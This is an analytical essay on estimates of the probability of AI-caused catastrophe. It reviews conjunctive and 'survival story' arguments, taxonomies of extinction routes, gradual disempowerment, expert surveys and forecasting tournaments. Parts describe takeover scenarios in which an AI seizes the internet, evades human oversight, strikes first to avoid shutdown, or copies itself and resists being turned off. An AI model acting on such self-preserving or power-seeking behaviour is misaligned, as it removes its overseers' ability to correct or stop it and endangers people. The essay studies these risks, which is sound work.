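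The commenter tried this with a version of Soares's argument, in which humanity is doomed if it has less than 20 years to prepare, if alignment is technically hard, or if the research community is not competent. For lack of time to be sufficient on its own, doom must be likely even if alignment is fairly easy and competent people are working on it. Those people would have to fail at a fairly easy problem for almost 20 years. The resulting AI would almost certainly have to place no value on human survival, and it would have to pursue its goals by seizing power on a large scale. All of these assumptions must be true together, so the claim that lack of time is sufficient is itself a conjunctive argument.

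Colbourn replied that 20 years was a "red herring", since we might have two years or less, and asked whether the objection would still work with two. He also thought it obvious that nobody was close to solving any of the four problems, and that present models were safe only because they were weak. An opponent would have to answer all four. He added that Carlsmith and his reviewers had assumed without argument that humanity is fine by default.

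The point about time is a good one, because competent researchers could easily fail at a moderately hard problem in two years. But Colbourn's reply mostly shows that the problems are unsolved, and an unsolved problem need not be fatal. Nobody has found a permanent solution to the misuse of nuclear weapons, yet humanity has survived them for 80 years. If each problem has a 20 percent chance of remaining unsolved and only half of such failures lead to catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe in the independent case is 34 percent instead of 59. If half of failures still lead to catastrophe, each problem would need an 88 percent chance of remaining unsolved for the total to reach 90 percent.

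Colbourn's case also relies on what he calls a security mindset, the habit of assuming that anything that can go wrong will. Another commenter accepted the claim that a powerful misaligned AI would exploit every weakness in people's defenses, but did not accept that any imperfect way of training AI will produce a misaligned one. Colbourn answered that he needed only the first claim, because an AI always starts out misaligned and good goals are a tiny target among all possible goals. The commenter replied that developers aim for that target, and that early systems are too weak for their misalignment to be fatal.

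Colbourn's list of four problems adds misuse and competition between people, which could cause a catastrophe even if alignment succeeds. It doesn't give a new reason to expect misaligned AI, because by this stage he is relying on the counting argument.

### Four ways to survive

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, also ask what would have to happen for humanity to survive, but they get a different structure. They describe four ways to survive, and any one of them is enough:

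- Technical plateau: scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Doom requires all four stories to fail, so its probability is the product of four probabilities of failure, each given that the earlier stories have failed. Cappelen and colleagues calculate this probability for several imaginary forecasters. The table gives the chance that each story succeeds if the ones to its left have failed.

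| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |

For the probability of doom to reach 50 percent, each story must have about an 84 percent chance of failing. Someone who assumes that extremely powerful AI will exist can ignore the two plateau stories, so alignment and oversight must each have about a 71 percent chance of failing to give the same result.

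The authors conclude only that the risk is at least 5 percent. They argue that if the two plateaus together have at most an 80 percent chance of preventing doom, keeping the risk below 5 percent requires at least a 75 percent chance that alignment or oversight works. They think that is a lot of confidence to place in methods with known difficulties.

Alignment and oversight are likely to fail together. An AI in conflict with people will try to evade their controls, and a research community that cannot align AI may not be able to monitor it either. This correlation raises the risk, whereas in Colbourn's argument correlation lowers it. If each of the four stories has a 50 percent chance of failing, the probability of doom is about 6 percent if they fail independently and 50 percent if they always fail together. Much of the disagreement between the two methods comes from treating related events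 as independent, so allowing for shared causes brings their estimates closer together.

Humanity needs only one story to succeed, but each story may need many things to go right. An AI that obeyed every instruction would be aligned with its user, but a terrorist could use it to kill everybody. For alignment to save humanity by itself, the AI must refuse such orders, so the alignment story includes much of what Colbourn lists separately as misuse.

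#### A period of thousands of years

Cappelen and colleagues consider a period of a few thousand years, which makes their estimates much higher than they would be for this century. They count near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as doom, but not the mere loss of political control.

Their doubts about oversight rest largely on the long period over which it must work. Every safety method relies on something that can fail, such as a human supervisor or an off switch, and small risks accumulate. AI could help make AI safer, but they expect danger to get ahead of safety at times, and one such period could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Even perfectly safe systems might not stay safe, because developers would be tempted to make them more powerful.

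A steady risk of 0.1 percent a year comes to about 5 percent over 50 years and 63 percent over 1,000 years. But the risk may change over time. If the first few decades with superintelligence are the most dangerous and people then find a lasting solution, most of the risk falls in this century.

#### Missing stories

In the commentary *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, Leonard Dung argues that the method gives an upper bound on the probability of doom because it may leave out ways to survive. Lists of ways to be destroyed, such as Carlsmith's, give a lower bound because they may also be incomplete. Dung recommends using both methods. If someone's lower bound is above their upper bound, at least one of their estimates must be wrong.

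Dung's example of a missing story is a world with many superhuman AIs, most of them misaligned, in which each prevents the others from taking over. One could add a category for all other ways to survive, but he thinks this would not help much, since nobody can estimate how likely possibilities are if they have not thought of them.

In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a fifth story but doubt that their method overestimates the risk by much. They compare the method to estimating whether a friend will miss a party, where a list of obvious reasons, such as illness or a canceled babysitter, will usually include the real one. The comparison isn't very convincing, because we have seen many people miss parties and have never seen a civilization live with superintelligence. Still, a fifth story would need a high probability to change the result much. If it had a 20 percent chance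 of saving us when the other four failed, an estimate of 50 percent would fall to 40 percent.

They also offer a simple model in which several AIs are safer than one. Suppose each AI has a 30 percent chance of being aligned. With one AI, humanity has a 30 percent chance of survival. With many, about 30 percent of them will be aligned, and if they all bargain peacefully, humanity survives with about 30 percent of the resources. The authors point out that the AIs might fight instead, or that the aligned ones might be weaker. The model also depends on each AI's chance of being aligned being independent of the others'. If every developer uses the same flawed method, there is a 70 percent chance that none of the AIs is aligned, and having many of them gives no protection.

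Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, doubts that one successful story would be enough. She cites Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), which distinguishes decisive from accumulative risks. A decisive risk is a sudden event such as an AI takeover, while an accumulative risk builds up as AI slowly weakens economic and political systems, until a shock causes a collapse from which they cannot recover. Vredenburgh compares this to a financial crisis in which banks gradually run down their reserves and nobody notices the danger until it is too late. AI that stopped improving long before superintelligence could still do this damage, so a technical plateau would not guarantee survival.

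Cappelen and colleagues answer that if weak AI could destroy humanity over several centuries, it would count as extremely powerful by their definition, and there would have been no technical plateau. This definition makes their formula correct, but it also makes a technical plateau less likely than most readers would assume. A forecaster who thinks only of superintelligence when estimating the probability of a plateau will underestimate the risk, so the method does not always give an upper bound.

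### Which routes are really separate

Adding the probabilities of different routes to doom works only if no outcome counts twice. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman divide the possibilities according to who, if anyone, intended to kill. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, consider only events that kill all or almost all humans, and sort them into five categories: unintentional killing, and intentional killing by states, by institutions, by individuals or by AI itself. A scenario that fits more than one category goes into the earliest. They illustrate each category with a story:

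| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Unintentional | Machines come to dominate the economy, solar panels replace farms, and people starve |
| States | Automated drone fleets respond to small border violations, and the conflict grows into a world war |
| Institutions | A robotics company at war with governments releases a pathogen |
| Individuals | Terrorists rehearse the killing of everyone in a simulated world, then do it |
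| AI | An AI takes over the internet, builds an economy that doesn't need people, and uses their bodies as material |

This rule lets us add the five probabilities, which would have to average 10 percent for the total to reach 50 percent. But Critch and Tsimerman give no probabilities, and the number of categories is not evidence about the total. Splitting "individuals" into terrorists and lone killers would make six categories without changing the total probability.

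The five categories do not have independent causes either. In every story except the one about terrorists, machines first take over much of the economy or the military, so a lasting limit on that kind of automation would make the other four less likely.

*The Economics of p(doom)* avoids double counting with a formula. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives two paths to doom after an AI takeover:

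p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the probability of transformative AI, p₂ that it takes over, p₃ that it is misaligned, and p₄ that it resists correction even though it is aligned. The factor (1 − p₃) limits the second path to cases that the first has not covered. If p₃ and p₄ are both 50 percent, doom follows 75 percent of takeovers, whereas adding the two without that factor would give 100 percent.

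Estimating each route separately can show that most of a person's p(doom) comes from an unexpected one. The review *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* gives a 2.6 percent chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone, and about an 8 percent chance that people use AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment. About three quarters of this total risk would remain even if developers solved alignment completely.

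### Gradual disempowerment

The best candidate for a separate route is one in which no AI ever tries to take over. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well mainly because they need people. Workers receive about 60 percent of US national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. Governments rely on their citizens' taxes. Even brutal past regimes depended on human labor and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs.

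If AI does most work better and more cheaply, this dependence ends. Companies that insist on close human supervision lose business to those that don't. A government that gets its money from taxing AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens want. People could try to protect their economic position through politics, but the companies that profit from replacing them would use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. In the milder version, people remain comfortable but lose their say over the future. In the worse version, AI companies outbid them for land and energy until they cannot afford to live.

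Aligning individual AI systems would not necessarily prevent this, because each system could do exactly what its owner wanted while competition pushed everyone toward an outcome nobody had chosen. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch predicts something similar, which he calls "industrial dehumanization". He expects it to lead to extinction after AGI because a growing and increasingly powerful group of people will be "okay with that".

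People with aligned AI could ask it to warn them and help them cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues show why this might fail, but they don't estimate how likely that is. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That objection matters less for P(doom|AGI), which already assumes AI that can do nearly all intellectual work, but people could still slow its spread after AGI arrives. The loss of influence might also not be permanent, since the worse version would probably provoke strong resistance long before people began to starve.

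Gradual disempowerment and takeover have different causes, but they are not independent. An AI that already ran factories, banks and armies could seize power much more easily. Critch deals with this overlap by classifying extinction in a loss-of-control event as loss of control, even if people had already given away much of their influence.

Colbourn's four problems then reduce to about three routes. Failures of outer and inner alignment both lead to a misaligned AI, so they count as one route. Misuse and gradual disempowerment are separate routes because each could cause a catastrophe even with AI that does what its users want. For the three routes to give a P(doom|AGI) of 50 percent, each needs a probability of only about 21 percent, given that the routes counted before it have not led to catastrophe. A figure near 21 percent is defensible for misalignment but has much less support for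 the other two. If misalignment has a probability of 21 percent, misuse 5 percent and gradual disempowerment 10 percent, the total is about a third.

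## Surveys of AI researchers and other experts

Survey researchers ask many people for a probability and combine their answers, usually without finding out how anyone reached theirs. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists, partly about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that about half of those who answered this question called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

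AI Impacts, a research group, has run a much larger survey four times, most recently in 2024. In June 2026 its *FAQ* on methods still described the 2024 results as "coming soon", so its newest published figures were from October 2023. Those figures are dated, because AI has become far more capable since then.

### Means and medians

Suppose ten researchers give probabilities of 0, 1, 2, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 50 and 75 percent. The median, or middle answer, is 5 percent. The mean is 16 percent, and more than three quarters of it comes from the two highest answers. If the highest answer were 99 percent instead of 75, the mean would rise to 18.4 percent and the median would stay at 5.

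The median describes a typical researcher. The mean is a better guide for someone who has no idea which of the ten researchers to believe, just as a person unsure which of two situations they are in should average the risks of both. But the mean also gives full weight to careless answers and to people who type 100 to make a point. The geometric mean of odds, which some forecasters prefer for combining opinions, fails here because a single answer of zero makes the result zero.

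### The 2023 results

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed researchers who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022, and 2,778 replied. Each respondent who reached the extinction questions saw one of three, chosen at random. Almost all of them also answered a question about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

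| Outcome | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| The long-run impact is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", assuming high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

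The means are higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. For the first question, the middle half of the answers spans 19 percentage points. Because the median is 5 percent, the top of that range must be between 19 and 24 percent. For the mean to be 16.2 percent, the most worried quarter of respondents must have averaged between about 30 and 60 percent.

The first three questions cover severe and permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, though news reports often call the 5 percent a probability of extinction. AI Impacts says it doesn't know how much of the total is literal extinction, and some respondents' comments suggest the share is low. The first question is close to an unconditional p(doom) with no time limit.

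### How the wording changes the answers

The second question covers only one cause of the outcome in the first, so its probability cannot be higher. Yet the median answer was twice as high, and the mean was about 3 percentage points higher. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the groups were large and the 2022 survey had shown the same pattern. Naming a cause may make the outcome easier to imagine. Some respondents may also have assumed that people would lose control and estimated only the chance of extinction after that.

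The fourth question had the opposite effect. Respondents had to assume that AI surpasses people at everything, which should raise the probability of disaster, but their mean answer was only 9 percent. They also had to divide 100 percent among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, so they probably gave less to the worst outcome than they would have if asked about it alone.

Wording affected forecasts of when AI will arrive even more. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast was a 50 percent chance by 2047. When they asked about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. Doing every occupation seems to require little more than doing every task, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

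People's estimates of small probabilities depend heavily on how they are asked for them. The later journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes an experiment in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. One group first saw examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were lower than those of the other participants by a factor of nearly a million.

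If AI researchers are equally easy to influence, some who answered 5 percent may believe in a far smaller risk. AI Impacts doubts this, because someone who believes the risk is one in a million and wants to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1, not 5. It would also be odd if the people who wrote 5 percent believed the risk was almost zero while those who wrote 20 percent meant what they said. These are good replies, but they don't show that respondents could tell a 5 percent risk from a 2 percent one.

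Most people answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can stay the same even when many answers change. On the fourth question, the mean fell from 14 to 9 percent between 2022 and 2023, and the share of respondents answering 10 percent or more fell from 48 to 38 percent, but the median was 5 percent both times. Because so many people choose exactly 10 percent, the difference between "10 percent or more" and "more than 10 percent" also matters, and Grace and colleagues use both phrases for the same figures. Only "10 percent or more" can be right for the second question, because if 51 percent of respondents had answered above 10 percent, the median would have been above 10 too.

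### The researchers who did not answer

Only 15 percent of the researchers invited in 2023 took part. If worried researchers were more likely to respond, the results would overstate how worried the field is. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and paying each participant $50. About 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit at the questions about extinction.

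Grace and colleagues also looked up public information about 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. People in industry were 61 percent as common among the respondents, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to respond as the average invitee. Neither difference seems to matter much, because people in industry and academia had the same median on the extinction questions, and seniority made little difference to the answers about extremely bad outcomes.

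The best evidence against a large bias is that the median was also 5 percent among respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. These respondents had no obvious reason to join a survey to raise the alarm.

We don't know what the 85 percent who did not respond believe, but we can calculate how much their answers could change the result. If their mean on the first question were 8 percent, about half that of the respondents, the mean for everyone invited would be about 9 percent. For the overall mean to reach 50 percent, the non-respondents would have to average 56 percent. Non-response could easily make the published figure too high or too low by half, but the mean across the field is very unlikely to be as high as 50 percent.

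### Who counts as an expert

Müller and Bostrom's 2012–2013 survey shows how much the choice of experts can matter. They asked four groups how good or bad the long-run impact would be if machines could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person.

| Group | Replies | Response rate | Mean probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of conferences on AGI and its risks | 72 | 65% | 24% |
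| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 18% |
| The 100 most cited living AI authors | 29 | 29% | 8% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 6% |

The mean for all respondents was 18 percent. It was that high partly because more than two fifths of the replies came from the AGI conferences. Müller or Bostrom had helped to organize the events in the first two rows, so the attendees knew who was asking and were much more likely to answer.

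Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* connects the AI Impacts survey with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has increasingly focused on existential risk from AI. Critics argue that the movement's speculation about the distant future draws attention away from discrimination, loss of privacy and other harms that AI already causes. Open Philanthropy helped fund the survey. AI Impacts responds that funding for such work has been easy to find, so it has little reason to please any one funder, and that much of the money goes to paying respondents to reduce bias.

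The complaint about distraction concerns which problems deserve attention, so it doesn't affect whether 5 percent is the right median. The respondents also worried about more familiar harms. When Grace and colleagues asked about eleven problems that might arise over the next thirty years, 86 percent of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest share for any of them.

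A harder objection is that publishing AI research does not make someone an expert on extinction. Only about 10 percent of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Safety researchers have thought about these effects much more, but many entered the field because they were already worried. Superforecasters have better forecasting records and give much lower figures, but most know less about AI. No group both has a proven record on questions like this and lacks a prior stake in the answer.

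### Whether knowing the arguments makes people worry

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested whether experts who worry less also know less about the arguments. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and got 111 responses. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were AI safety researchers. They rated how well they knew various technical terms and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

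Respondents fell into two loose camps. One sees AI as a controllable tool, and its members tended to agree that future AI will have no goals of its own, that people can always turn it off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. The other sees AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive for self-preservation. The camps overlap, since 77 percent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

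Sixty-three percent of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Those who knew it better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that answer. The contrast was sharper for "scalable oversight", the study of how people can supervise AI more capable than themselves. Of those who knew the term well, 15 percent agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

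Field suggests that skepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. The correlations cannot show this, because learning the arguments may make people worry, but worried people may also be more likely to read them. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship that Field also attended. They know the terms and worry more, so including them could produce a correlation even if there were none among the other experts.

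One part of the study could have separated cause from effect, because Field gave each participant one of four short texts at random. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Opinions moved slightly toward concern, but not by enough to show that the texts had any effect. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment would probably have missed a modest effect.

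In the AI Impacts survey, the median answer to the extinction questions was 9 percent among respondents who had thought a lot about the subject and 5 percent among those who had thought little. Even if thinking more about the subject caused the whole difference, it would multiply the odds of doom by less than 2, while going from 5 to 50 percent requires multiplying them by 19.

### An audience at Harvard

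In March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard University about his book with Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the survey answers that 89 of the about 180 people present gave both before and after the event.

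Respondents answered the first AI Impacts question under the assumption that AI companies would go on "largely unimpeded by external intervention". The median answer rose from the 40 to 60 percent range before the event to the 60 to 80 percent range afterwards, and the estimated mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The share who gave 40 percent or more rose from 57 to 65 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 stayed in the same range.

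Estimates changed most among people who had heard only a little about the subject. Nine of these 15 people raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them, although ten people are too few to show a trend.

The audience had chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so it represents neither the public nor AI researchers. Before anybody spoke, its mean estimate was 34 points higher than the AI researchers' in 2023, a gap more than five times the change during the event. The answer format may account for part of this gap. The researchers could type any number, while the audience chose from seven ranges, only one of which was below 5 percent. People who are unsure often pick the middle of a scale, which here was labeled "roughly a coin flip".

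The change during the event is better evidence of causation than Field's correlations, because the same people answered twice within about an hour. But there was no comparison group, and some participants may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker. There was also no follow-up to check whether the change lasted. The rise in the average from 50.5 to 56.9 percent corresponds to a Bayes factor of only about 1.3.

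### Catastrophe within five years

The most recent large study of experts, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), concerns much smaller disasters. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk over three rounds using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own.

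The experts considered the period from late 2025 to late 2030 under two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organizations keep their existing practices and add no new measures against AI risks. In the other, they adopt pragmatic new measures. The experts divided their probability for each risk among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or less tangible damage on the scale of a civilization, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy.

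Under business as usual, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks. It was 21.5 percent for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, and 16.6 percent for harm from competition between developers or states. With pragmatic measures, all 24 risks stayed above 5 percent, and five stayed above 10 percent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power.

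These are not estimates of p(doom). A million deaths is about one person in 8,000, and $100 billion is a tenth of the $1 trillion in damage that Carlsmith's fourth premise requires. That premise is itself two steps before existential catastrophe in his argument. An expert could put the chance of such a disaster by 2030 at 20 percent and the chance of extinction close to zero.

The 24 risks also can't be added up, because they overlap and affect one another. If each had an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 71 percent. But an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and competition between developers would make many of the other risks worse. The experts' final answers are not fully independent either, because each expert had seen what the others thought. Sharing views can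 correct misunderstandings, but it can also hide dissent.

### How many experts give 50 percent or more

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, fewer than a quarter of respondents gave 50 percent or more on any one of the three extinction questions. Three quarters of the answers were below about 25 percent on the first and third questions and below about 40 percent on the second. On the question about extremely bad outcomes, only one respondent in ten gave 25 percent or more, so at most a tenth gave 50 percent or more.

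After the Harvard event, at least half of the matched audience members chose a range above 60 percent, but they were not a sample of experts. Field published only degrees of agreement, and the Delphi results are averages for smaller disasters, so neither shows what share of respondents would put the probability of doom at 50 percent or more.

An estimate of 50 percent is a minority view among AI researchers, but not rare enough to dismiss as eccentric. The surveys are better evidence against a figure near zero, because about half of the respondents put the risk at 10 percent or more for some wordings of the question, and even those who had barely considered the subject gave a median estimate of 5 percent. Someone who starts from the survey mean of 16 percent needs further evidence with a Bayes factor of about 5 to reach 50 percent.

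A new survey with a median estimate of 50 percent would be some evidence for a probability of doom that high if it reached a broad sample of researchers and the median stayed about the same when the question was worded differently. It would be weaker evidence if the respondents had all been persuaded by the same argument, since their answers would then be only as reliable as that argument.

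## Forecasting tournaments

Participants in a forecasting tournament spend weeks or months on their answers, explain them to one another and compete for prizes, whereas people who answer a survey usually spend a few minutes on each question and gain nothing by being right. The psychologist Philip Tetlock used such tournaments to find the first superforecasters, who earned their records mainly on political and economic questions that resolved within about two years. In 2022 Tetlock and his colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) used the method to forecast the risk of human extinction.

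### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. Over four stages, participants wrote their forecasts and reasons, discussed them in teams and revised them.

A prize for correctly predicting extinction has the same flaw as a bet on it, since nobody would be alive to collect. If people survive, the forecasters have to wait until 2100 to find out who was right. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argues for a substitute called reciprocal scoring, which FRI used for all forecasts beyond 2030. Each participant gave a probability and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Those who predicted the others best got the highest scores. FRI also offered prizes for good written explanations.

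Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, reports these medians. The experts in the table are the 30 or so who specialized in AI.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe: more than 10% of humans die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction: fewer than 5,000 humans remain | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
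| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 is 3 percent, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, but both are far below 50 percent. Raising the experts' figure to 50 percent would take evidence with a Bayes factor of about 32, and raising the superforecasters' would take a factor of about 260. Neither estimate covers a takeover that most people survive, so a participant's full p(doom) could be higher.

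Doubts about whether AGI would arrive explain only part of the low figures. After the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that AGI exists by 2070. Among the 78 superforecasters who answered, the median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent. The AI experts' median rose from 2 to 6 percent. When FRI extended the period to 2200, the medians were 3 percent for the superforecasters and 7 percent for the experts.

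Participants who gave low figures argued that killing everybody would be extremely difficult, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would gain little by hunting them down. They also expected people to defend themselves and to keep AI away from critical systems. Others replied that companies would hand those systems to AI because it would run them more efficiently, that an AI might attack first to avoid being shut down, and that it might need to succeed only once.

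Although the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, they thought AI was five times as likely to cause extinction. When FRI asked both groups how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, each gave the largest share to AI.

### Why months of argument changed so little

The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped the two groups would learn from each other. According to its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants and even with money on offer for persuading others.

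Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, point out that this would be puzzling if participants had weighed evidence as Bayes' rule requires. They think it more likely that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on distant questions because a wrong forecast would not embarrass them soon. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

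The format may also be to blame. Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, writes in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* that the discussion was spread over 59 questions when it should have focused on a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI would pass human ability. He didn't notice anyone with substantial machine learning expertise. Another participant recalled that teammates were mostly anonymous usernames and that replies often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning.

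The experts were also an unusual group by the end. Fifty-one percent of them dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. About 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. People who already worried about extinction were probably more willing to spend a summer debating the risk.

Reciprocal scoring, which measures how well forecasters predict other people's answers, gave one reason to prefer the lower figures. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure had a median of 0.088 percent for AI extinction by 2100, and the top fifth of AI experts, only five people, had a median of 0.24 percent. If people who understand other forecasters also understand the world better, their estimates deserve more weight. But people tend to assume that others think as they do. Most participants gave low figures, so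 those who did would tend to score well even if the true risk were high. The superforecasters also outscored the experts only at predicting one another, and many of them had been discussing forecasts together for years.

### Bringing the two sides together

In April and May 2023, FRI tried again with fewer people and a single subject, AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven participants, nine of them superforecasters, were skeptical about the risk. The other eleven were concerned experts, whom FRI found through Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism community. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project over eight weeks, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

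Before the project, the skeptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.10 percent, and the concerned group's was 25 percent. Afterwards, the medians had changed little, to 0.12 and 20 percent. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because GPT-4 had made politicians and the public pay more attention to AI, not because of the discussions.

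Rosenberg and colleagues defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A permanent AI takeover that left a large and comfortable human population would not count. The concerned group's 20 percent therefore leaves out a major part of what many people mean by doom.

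#### The search for cruxes

FRI asked both groups to look for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best candidates was a finding by METR, an organization that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The skeptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but would take such a demonstration seriously. The concerned participants would worry less if several more years passed without one.

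For a typical pair with one person from each group, learning the answer would reduce the gap between their estimates from 22.7 percentage points to an expected 21.5, or by about 5 percent. Answers to questions about the economy and many AI abilities would narrow it even less. The concerned participants most wanted to know about progress in alignment research, while the skeptics most wanted to know about new lethal technologies and AI that visibly sought power.

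Arithmetic makes a reduction much larger than 5 percent unlikely. Suppose a concerned person at 25 percent and a skeptic at 1 percent agree that a warning sign has an even chance of appearing by 2030. If it appears, their estimates rise to 35 and 2 percent, and if it doesn't, they fall to 15 and 0 percent. The gap will be either 33 or 15 points, which averages 24, the same as it is now. The average gap can shrink only if the two people disagree about how likely the sign is. In the 2022 tournament, the most and least worried participants agreed to a surprising extent about 45 short-run indicators, so there was little near-term disagreement for events to settle. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a later FRI study, tested another way of finding informative questions.

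#### Agreement over a thousand years

The two groups' estimates were much closer when FRI asked about a longer period and a wider range of harm. The median probability given to at least one very bad outcome from AI in the next thousand years was 40 percent in the concerned group and 30 percent among the skeptics. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and a fall in average human well-being to below 4 out of 10. Both groups gave about a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100.

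The two groups disagreed mainly about what would follow, and when. The concerned group's median estimate of the year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. A 30 percent risk spread evenly over a thousand years is only about 3.5 percent a century, and the skeptics expected much of that harm to stop short of extinction. The skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived.

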